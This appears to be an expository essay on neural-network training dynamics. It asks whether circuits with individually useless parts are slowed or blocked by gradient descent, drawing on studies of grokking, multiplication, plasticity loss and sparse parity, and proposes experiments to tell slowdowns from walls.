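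Ziyin and colleagues trained nonlinear networks with two hidden layers of 32 units on synthetic tasks and gradually weakened the signal. Below some signal strength, both the ReLU and smooth-activation networks stayed trapped at zero, though linear regression still learned something. With strong enough weight decay, an 18-layer image classifier also fell to the level of a model that had learned nothing, while a linear model still did better. The researchers warn that their theory covers linear networks and describes nonlinear ones only approximately, mainly near zero.

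*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers trained on modular arithmetic only memorised their training examples when weight decay was too weak, went on to generalise when it was moderate, and collapsed when it was too strong.

### A simpler solution that is already in place

A network may learn a simpler rule before the parts of a better one can form. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman et al. (2024) trained transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for each token depend only on the token before it. Each sequence came from a new chain, so the network had to infer the probabilities from the sequence itself. A simple rule counts how often each token has appeared so far. A better rule counts how often each token has followed the current one. This requires the comparison with previous tokens that an induction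 circuit makes.

The networks first gave every token the same probability, then learned a simple rule, and then switched rapidly to a better one. Edelman and colleagues found evidence that the simple rule may have delayed the better one, but it did not prevent the networks from learning it.

A simple calculation shows how such a delay can arise without any opposing gradient. Suppose that every example has a label of +1 or −1 and two features that both reveal it. The easy feature has size 1 and the hard feature has size 0.1. The network multiplies them by the weights w and v, so its lead for the correct label is m = w + 0.1v, and the loss is ln(1 + e^−m). The push on the hard feature's weight is

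push on v = 0.1/(1 + e^m)

When the easy feature has raised m to 5, this push is about 75 times weaker than at the start. If the network had only the hard feature, v would reach 1 after about 20 units of time. With the easy feature present, it takes about 24,000. The push on v always points the right way, but it is weak because the easy feature already fits the examples. Pezeshki and colleagues studied this effect in 2021 under the name gradient starvation.

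The delay is much shorter if the easy feature fails on some examples. If it is missing from one example in a hundred, the gradients on v from those examples stay at nearly full strength, so learning v slows by at most a factor of 100. In the Markov chains, the simple rule leaves much of the loss unexplained on most sequences, so this kind of starvation should be mild.

Memorisation is the extreme case, because it can fit every training example. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) argues that a transformer's feed-forward layers first memorise the data, and that the transformer then stops learning the general structure because the training loss is almost zero. Weight decay slowly erodes the memorised solution until the loss rises slightly, which restores the gradient towards the general solution. If decay shrinks the weights by 0.01% per step, halving them takes about 6,900 steps, and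 a decay ten times weaker takes ten times as long. On this account, the gradient would never return without weight decay.

The claim that learning halts is probably too strong, because the general circuit grew steadily in Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network. However, weight decay could have driven that growth even when the prediction errors gave almost no gradient. Weight decay can create one barrier, a local minimum at zero for a circuit with three weak parts, and remove the other, a memorised solution that blocks a better one.

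### Why a barrier on a straight line is weak evidence

Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2025), in *Easing Optimization Paths*, also studied a network that stopped at memorisation, and they attributed the failure to a barrier in the loss. They trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of 12 numbers from 0 to 3. The task was to predict the sum of the first five numbers, modulo 4. The training set contained 2,048 of the almost 17 million possible sequences. A network trained from scratch memorised this set and did poorly on new sequences.

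The researchers then trained a network for 3,000 epochs on an easier version of the task that used only the numbers 0 and 1, followed by 7,000 epochs on the original task. This network generalised. During the easier version, the attention layer had learned to attend only to the first five positions, so the later layer already received useful input when the harder task began.

Odonnat and colleagues measured the loss along the straight line between the memorising weights and the generalising weights. The loss rose steeply in between. They concluded that this barrier explains why the first network could not leave its local minimum.

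A loss barrier on the straight line between two solutions doesn't show that they are separated, because training doesn't have to move in a straight line. For example, adding a spare pair of weights to the two-weight model gives the loss ½(1 − ab − cd)². The weights a = b = 1 with c = d = 0 solve the task, and so do a = b = −1 with c = d = 0. On the straight line between them, all four weights pass through zero, where the loss is 0.5. The curve a = b = cos θ, c = d = sin θ connects the same two solutions as θ goes from 0 to π, and the loss is zero everywhere on it because cos² θ + sin² θ = 1. At θ = π/2, where the first pair changes sign, the spare pair solves the task alone.

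Real networks can also have low-loss paths around a barrier. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and, independently, Draxler and colleagues trained image classifiers from different random starts. Both groups found that the loss was high on the straight lines between the trained networks but stayed nearly as low as at the ends along certain curved paths. Those paths connect networks that had each learned the task well, so they don't show that such a path exists between a memorising and a generalising solution. They show only that a barrier on the straight line doesn't rule one out.

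Even a low-loss path might not help, since gradient descent needs a slope to follow. Both of Odonnat and colleagues' networks fit their training data, so a path between them with low training loss would be nearly flat. A memorising network on such a path has almost no gradient in either direction, and it could stay there without any barrier around it. The line also starts where the failed run ended, so it gives no information about the gradient at the random start, where the run might still have gone either way.

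### Multiplication, a failure in ordinary training

Transformers have trouble learning to multiply long numbers without writing out intermediate steps. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four heads per layer on products of two four-digit numbers. The training set had 80,800 examples, written with the lowest digit first. The network got about 1% of the answers completely right. Its accuracy levelled off after 13 epochs and was the same after 60. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

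The architecture can do the task, although ordinary training didn't find weights that solve it. Bai and colleagues also trained the small network with implicit chain of thought, a method that first includes the intermediate steps in the training examples and then removes a few of their tokens at every epoch. By the end, the examples contained only the two numbers and the answer, and the network multiplied perfectly.

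The network consistently learned the answer's two lowest digits and its highest digit first, then the third-lowest. The loss on the four remaining middle digits levelled off. Bai and colleagues concluded that the network was stuck in a local optimum that lacks the connections between distant digits that the middle digits need.

Long multiplication shows why the middle digits are hardest. In 12 × 34, the last digit needs only 2 × 4 = 8. The next digit needs 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives 0 and carries 1. With two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right needs the sum of four products plus the carry from the digits to its right, and only the last digit of this total is written in that position.

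We can calculate how much a network gains from getting some of these four products right. Suppose each digit is random from 0 to 9 and the network already knows the carry.

| Products the network has right | Best possible accuracy on the digit | Squared error left in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 100% |
| 1 | 11.6% | 75% |
| 2 | 14.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 25% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% |

In the accuracy column, the task resembles sparse parity because the first product adds less than one percentage point. The gain is still above zero because a product of two random digits is even three quarters of the time and ends in 0 more than a quarter of the time. The signal for each product is therefore weak but points in the right direction, at least in this simplified version of the task.

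The last column probably explains why another of Bai and colleagues' methods worked. They added a second loss that trained two attention heads to predict the running sum before the network reduces it to a single digit. Each correct product then removes a quarter of the squared error, regardless of the others. With this extra loss, the small network reached 99% accuracy without seeing any intermediate steps.

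None of this shows that the ordinary gradient opposes the solution. Bai and colleagues inferred the local optimum from losses that stopped falling and from the size of the gradient for each digit. A gradient measured on a small batch has a nonzero size even if the average gradient is zero, and its size doesn't reveal its direction. The flat stretch is also short compared with those that weak gradients can cause. Sixty epochs is less than five times the 13 that the network took to reach its plateau, whereas in the sparse parity model of Barak and colleagues, the error stayed near 50% for almost all of training.

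A simpler solution may also contribute. The stuck network got about 81% of individual digits right, or roughly 6.5 out of 8. If its four learned digits were nearly perfect, the four middle ones were right about 62% of the time on average, far more often than chance. It may have estimated the higher digits from the rough size of the two numbers, which lowers the loss without computing any of the exact products. This would weaken the signal for the exact method, as in the calculation with two features, but wouldn't necessarily reverse it.

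Results from other training recipes make a true barrier less likely. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to write the product of two five-digit numbers directly, with over 99.9% accuracy. They used more layers, put the lowest digit of the answer first and included a larger share of easy examples. Bai and colleagues also used many layers and put the lowest digit first, but their network failed on shorter numbers. The easy examples may explain the different results, though the studies also differ in other ways, including their training data.

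Easy examples such as 1234 × 0020 would help because most of the digit products are zero, so each remaining product determines a digit of the answer almost by itself. The network can then learn single products with full credit and combine them later, which resembles the staircase targets of Abbe and colleagues.

Qiu and colleagues saw such an order when they trained a one-layer transformer to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit. It first learned products that need no carry, then learned the carry together with the products that produce one. The loss on adding the carry to the next digit stayed flat until the network could compute the carry, and then fell. The network learned carries that run through several digits last. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar order in addition, where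 the last digit, which needs no carry, converged much faster than the others.

A model with two billion weights from Yang and colleagues (2023) levelled off at 95% accuracy on multiplication, which Bai and colleagues take as a sign that larger models don't solve the problem. But 95% is far from 1%, and Qiu and colleagues describe the same model as trained to work step by step, so it isn't a clean test of either view.

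Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the distance between digits is not the real difficulty in learning multiplication. Wei arranged the digit products of two binary numbers in a grid, so that each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 weights, applied repeatedly to the whole grid, learned the rule in about 4,000 training steps. After training on numbers of up to six bits, it multiplied 4,096-bit numbers without error in the tests. Transformers and other architectures also learned the single step perfectly on the same grid, but failed when repeating it on grids larger than those used in training.

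This shows that the layout matters a great deal, and Wei also notes that transformers can fit multiplication when the length of the numbers is fixed. But Wei's training gave the network the correct result of every step, so each part of the computation could receive credit before the other parts were learned. We can therefore infer little from this result about the gradient in ordinary training, where only the final answer counts.

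The failure of ordinary training on multiplication therefore looks more like a practical barrier than a true one. A solution exists for the four-digit network, a weak signal towards it should exist too, and a different mix of examples was enough for training to succeed on a harder version of the task. Bai and colleagues' plateau could still reflect a true barrier for their particular data and starting weights, because nobody has measured the direction of the average gradient there.

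## Do the documented cases show that most barriers are slowdowns?

Induction heads, modular addition and small parities all formed, even though their parts seemed useless alone. Among the failures, the climbing game has a gradient that points the wrong way, and direct multiplication probably has one that is too weak. It is tempting to treat the successes as the rule. The argument for doing so has four premises:

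1. When training starts, every component's partner is faintly present by chance.
2. The weak gradient that results points towards the component's useful form.
3. Each improvement in one component strengthens the gradient on its partners.
4. Networks have learned circuits that seemed impossible to assemble one part at a time.

The premises about chance, direction and reinforcement show that gradient descent can eventually learn a circuit, but not how long that takes. A parity of ten inputs among 1,000 gives each relevant weight a gradient in the right direction, yet learning it would take about 30 billion years. The argument therefore rules out a true barrier but not a practical one. To conclude that a missing partner usually delays a circuit and rarely stops it, we must also assume that the reinforcement loop finishes within a realistic training budget, and the evidence for that assumption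 has to come from the documented successes.

### Does every partner start out faintly present?

Chance overlap comes from random weights, but many circuits form only after training has changed the weights considerably, when less of that randomness may remain.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of small tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of photograph apart, such as cats and houses, and the tasks did not get harder over time. The networks classified up to 88% of new images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they were at best slightly better than a linear network. Dohare and colleagues attribute this loss of plasticity to a gradual loss of variety among the networks' units. The random initial weights make the units varied, but during training many become dormant and others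 become similar to one another.

A dormant unit is of little use as a partner, and two identical units offer only one chance overlap between them. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) proved in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* that both conditions can be permanent. Saturated units stay frozen just as dead ReLU units do, and minibatch noise can't separate exact copies because it moves them all identically. However, in experiments with small networks, one step with added random noise of 1% of the gradient's size began to separate the copies. Vision transformers also left the trapped state after a small disturbance but didn't move far from it.

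Losing units should slow the formation of new circuits only modestly. With 1,000 input dimensions, the best of 1,000 random units has an overlap of about 0.12 with a useful direction, and the best of 100 still has about 0.10. By the K-part growth law, a four-part circuit would take only about 1.5 times as long to form if the network lost 90% of its units. This assumes that the remaining units are still random. In a trained network, they already serve other functions, and adapting them to a new circuit may disrupt those functions.

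Most of this evidence comes from small networks that switch between unrelated tasks, whereas a language model usually trains on one large mixture of text. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-style models with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting the embeddings. The models cycled through eight languages, reading 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how fast its loss fell. More training on the other languages helped at first, but eventually every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly, and the smaller ones reached that point earlier. The three models trained on all eight languages mixed together also began to learn Vietnamese more slowly, so the slowdown doesn't require abrupt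 changes of task.

In the researchers' fit, doubling the parameters delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8, and a model with a billion parameters would start to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. The effect was small, and differences in how much each language helps with Vietnamese often hid it. The researchers looked at growing weights, dormant units and attention heads with extreme patterns, but none consistently matched the decline. In the 53-million-parameter model, over 95% of the units in one layer became dormant. The 12-million-parameter model declined the most, but its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle.

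Slower learning of Vietnamese also doesn't tell us whether a circuit with missing partners can still form. Dong's experiment, where small language models eventually stopped forming induction circuits on a fixed mix of text, tests that more directly, but it has few runs. Prakash, He and colleagues found in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that before networks fail on a new task, most of the meaningful curvature of the loss at the start of that task disappears. This may help explain why circuits stop forming. A two-part circuit grows out of a saddle because the loss curves downward in some direction, and without that curvature nothing would amplify a faint overlap.

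The usual reply is that plasticity can be preserved or restored. Dohare and colleagues prevented the loss of plasticity on their tasks by occasionally resetting a few little-used units, about one every 200 updates in one experiment. A reset unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. As with LoRA's zero matrix, the outgoing weights receive an ordinary gradient immediately. The method ranks units by how much they contribute to the next layer, so a newly reset unit ranks last. Dohare and colleagues therefore protected it from another reset for its first 100 or 1,000 updates, to give it time to become useful.

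Penalising large weights also helped in many of their experiments. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the effective learning rate again can recover much of the feature learning seen early in training. According to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), the problem is much smaller when tasks change gradually. So the first premise holds for newly initialised weights, but whether it holds in trained networks depends on how they were trained.

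### Does the faint signal point the right way?

For a component that can start out nearly silent, there is a general reason to expect a gradient in the right direction. Suppose a language model gives two candidate tokens equal probability, and a new component adds m to the lead of one of them. Its untrained partner chooses which one, and chooses correctly with probability ½ + δ. For small m, the average loss is about

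0.693 − δm + m²/8

The benefit is proportional to m, while the added loss from wrong choices is proportional to m². Some positive m therefore lowers the loss however small δ is, and the best value is 4δ. If the partner is right 51% of the time, m grows to 0.04 and stays there until the partner improves. If the partner is right only 49% of the time, m becomes −0.04, which works equally well.

A component that starts at m = 1 with the same partner gets an opposing gradient at first, but it shrinks only to 0.04, where it still provides a signal for its partner.

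The agents in the climbing game don't have this option because each must always choose some action, so a mismatch lowers their reward as directly as a match raises it. Added penalties can also reverse the gradient on small weights. A penalty on the weights' absolute size does this for circuits of two or more parts, and weight decay does it for circuits of three or more.

Most known failures have either no usable signal, as with dead units and the padded targets of Abbe and colleagues, or a penalty that outweighs the signal, as with the climbing game and small weights under strong decay. The second premise would be a good default if failures always needed one of these conditions, but these cases don't establish that, because researchers built most of them to show exactly these causes. Where a failure arose in ordinary training, as with multiplication, nobody has measured which way the average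 gradient points.

### Does the loop finish in time?

The documented circuits have about two to five parts. In the K-part model with every part starting at 0.01, five parts need 330,000 units of time and eight would need about 170 billion. Success with two or three parts is therefore very weak evidence about circuits with eight parts that must all improve together.

The feedback in the documented cases is also dense. A language model receives an error signal at every token, and an induction circuit can improve several predictions within one text when a phrase repeats. A system that gets a single reward at the end of a long task receives far less feedback per example, so it needs many more examples to distinguish the signal from the noise.

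Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, show how quickly a learnable task can become too hard to learn as its input grows. In one task, a transformer reads a row of S random bits and must output a second row, where each output bit is the parity of a set of s input bits that stays fixed throughout training. With 8 input bits, the networks learned every value of s. With 16, they struggled when s was about 8. With 32, they almost always failed within 10,000 steps unless s was 1 or 32. For s = 16, there are about 600 million possible sets of input bits.

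In another task, networks had to predict how rows of coloured cells change from one step to the next. Each cell depends on only three neighbouring cells in the previous row, and the same rule applies at every row length. The plateau lengthened steadily as the rows did, and no network made progress on 512 cells in 10,000 steps. When the researchers raised the attention scores of the relevant cells from the start, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every length. The results for shorter rows suggest that the 512-cell networks faced a slowdown that lasted longer than 10,000 steps, which would be hard to tell from the 512-cell runs alone. The test was also short, since Singh and colleagues' small transformers needed about 200,000 iterations just for the transition.

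Training may instead build large circuits in stages that each lower the loss, as in the staircase targets. If the first two parts of the five-part circuit help together, and each later part helps as soon as the earlier ones are in place, the total time falls from 330,000 units to fewer than ten. This speedup applies to real tasks only if they have such stages.

Some evidence supports each side. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) tracked the subskills of arithmetic in small transformers and found that the networks often learned them in parallel or in the reverse of the natural order, for example higher digits before lower ones. Partial solutions can thus reduce the loss during training even if they aren't the stages a person would choose. They may also not lead to the full algorithm, as when a multiplication network only estimates the highest digits.

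Training may also avoid the long circuit. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, studied a graph in which many separate paths of equal length start from one root. The network receives the end of one path and has to write out the path from the root. To choose the first step, it must in principle trace the path back edge by edge, with no credit for the intermediate steps. Transformers fail at this even on small graphs when the graph is in the prompt. When the network instead memorised the edges of one fixed graph in its weights, it found paths it had never seen in full, even on very large graphs.

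The network had arranged the graph's points so that their positions reflected distances along the graph, which reduced a long chain of lookups to roughly one step. Noroozizadeh and colleagues can only partly explain why training tends to produce this arrangement. Because the network solved the task without assembling a long chain, its success is poor evidence that gradient descent can assemble one.

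Another reply is that a large network is redundant, with many heads that could play each part. In Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, adding heads consistently lowered the final loss on both tasks. On the parity task, even 128 heads with a single dimension each worked, so the number of heads mattered more than their size. Extra candidates help most when some happen to start in a much better position than others, which rarely happens in the climbing game.

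### The circuits nobody reports

Researchers who study circuits usually start with a trained network that can already do a task and work out how it does it. They can't examine circuits that never formed, so the fourth premise rests on a sample that excludes them.

Selective reporting can greatly inflate the share of slowdowns among documented cases. Suppose half of all barriers are slowdowns and half are walls, and that researchers report 90% of the circuits that form and 5% of those that don't. About 95% of the reported cases will then be slowdowns. If only a fifth of all barriers were slowdowns, they would still make up about 82% of the reported cases at the same reporting rates.

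People do report some failures, such as those on multiplication, large parities and path-finding in the prompt, because they expected the network to succeed. They never report a failure to learn a useful computation that nobody has thought of.

Selection also affects which training runs are seen, because studies of scale usually plot only one run for each model size, as Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that could not. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size, although plotting one run per size could make the improvement look sudden. No run succeeded at the smallest sizes. One-layer networks failed at every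 width, but they added numbers of the trained lengths perfectly, so they were not stuck on a plateau in the training loss. They had learned a solution that fit the training data but did not extend to longer numbers.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a real language model with half a billion parameters. In each of 80 runs, they replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, then continued training on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all 80 scored about as well as random guessing or better. A model three times as large reached that level consistently at 10%.

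Baherwani and colleagues studied ten random initialisations for each of five sizes of Pythia. On a task that requires continuing a repeated sequence, some of the small models had not succeeded by the end of training. All ten succeeded at 160 million parameters, as did all ten at 410 million, and larger models learned the task earlier on average. This suggests that the small models' failures are slowdowns in the sense that adding parameters removed them, but it doesn't show that those models would have succeeded with more training. The researchers didn't select seeds by outcome, but they did choose tasks that at least some Pythia models learn.

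### What does "usually" count?

Whether most barriers are slowdowns depends heavily on which circuits are counted. There are about 1.07 billion different parities of 30 inputs. Only about 32,000 of them, or 0.003%, involve four inputs or fewer, the range that Barak and colleagues' networks learned. Most of the rest involve around 15 inputs, where Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' network did no better than chance. Barriers are therefore mostly slowdowns among parities of up to four inputs, but mostly walls among all parities.

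If we count only circuits found in trained networks, every barrier is a slowdown by definition, because training got past it. To make predictions about training, we would need to count all the circuits that would lower a network's loss if someone installed them, including those no network has ever learned, and nobody can list these. One could instead fix a set of tasks before training and report every outcome, as Baherwani and colleagues do in their sweeps over row length and the number of relevant bits. But even there, the results change from nearly all successes at 8 bits to nearly all failures at 32.

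The documented cases do refute the claim that gradient descent can't build a circuit whose parts are useless alone. Two or three well-understood successes are enough for that, even if the cases are a biased sample.

### Experiments that tell the cases apart

One can test a particular barrier instead of estimating how common walls are. The table gives the expected result of each experiment for steady drift that finishes within the budget, rare jumps, a practical wall caused by overly slow drift, and a true wall.

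| Experiment | Steady drift | Rare jump | Practical wall | True wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient with the partner missing | Right direction, detectable within the training budget | Too small to matter | Right direction, but detectable only with far more data | Wrong direction |
| Nudge the component slightly, then resume training | Circuit forms sooner | Nudge is soon lost in the noise | Slightly faster progress, still no circuit | Component returns to where it was |
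| Install the partner at fractional strength | Wait shortens smoothly | Fewer parts left to line up, waits still random | Apparent threshold that falls with longer training | Threshold that stays put |
| Less sampling noise | Same wait or shorter | Usually a longer wait | May bring the circuit within reach | Little change |
| More candidate units | Slightly shorter wait | Wait shrinks in proportion | Little change | Helps only if some start past the threshold |
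| Many random seeds | Nearly all succeed at similar times | Success times vary widely | Nearly all fail | All fail except lucky starts |
| Higher input dimension | Wait grows slowly | Wait grows very fast | Wait grows as a high power | Lucky starts become rarer |

To measure the gradient, one can take a network whose circuit has formed, reset both the component and its partner to their initial random weights, and record the component's gradient on each of many examples. The reference direction is the gradient the component gets with the finished partner installed. The finished partner should come from the same initialisation, since Singh and colleagues found that otherwise its output may not match what the other layer reads.

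Detecting an average push p at three standard errors takes 9/p² examples, nine times as many as the earlier 1/p² rule gives, or 90 billion for a push of 0.00001. If the average is still indistinguishable from zero after as many examples as the whole training run contains, whether the gradient is zero or just weak makes no practical difference unless the partner later grows. The induction experiments used clamping but did not measure the average push.

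Nudging a component's weights can help show whether a barrier is present. In the two-weight model with a = b = 0.02, raising a to 0.03 lowers the loss by about 0.0002. With the cost of 0.05 per unit of weight, the same nudge raises the loss by 0.0003. Changes this small can be measured only by using the same examples before and after the nudge, so that most of the sampling noise cancels. A large nudge can miss the barrier, since raising both weights to 0.15 lowers the loss even with the cost. Resuming training after the nudge, as in the noise experiments of Joudaki and colleagues, is more informative than the loss alone because it shows whether the weights return to their earlier values.

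Installing a missing partner in full shows whether its absence is the bottleneck. Baherwani and colleagues took the first saved Pythia checkpoint that could do a task and copied the attention patterns of up to 16 of its heads into the previous checkpoint. This restored most of the missing ability, and copying more heads restored more, so the later layers could already use the right patterns. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) started training from a subnetwork extracted after generalisation, which greatly shortened the delay before generalisation on several tasks, including sparse parity.

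Neither experiment can detect a threshold, because that requires testing partners of several intermediate strengths with more than one training budget. With a budget of 1,000 units of time, three-part circuits finish only if their parts start above about 0.001. This looks like a threshold, but ten times the budget lowers it to 0.0001. The threshold that weight decay creates does not change with training time.

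When even a fully installed circuit doesn't lower the loss, the network may be unable to represent the solution. This could explain why Zhao and colleagues' smallest networks never succeeded.

Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 successes in a row. Successful runs can also form different circuits. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained a three-layer transformer from several thousand seeds on a task that only an induction circuit can solve. The network could build that circuit in three ways, and the initial weights influenced which one formed. The loss alone would not reveal this, so the researchers identified the circuit by keeping one candidate at a time and removing the others.

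The wait grows with dimension, at a rate that rises steeply with the number of weak parts. Measuring the wait at several small dimensions can therefore show how many weak parts have to grow together, and whether a larger network could still learn the same circuit in a practical amount of time. This extrapolation can underestimate the wait, as it does for sparse parity.
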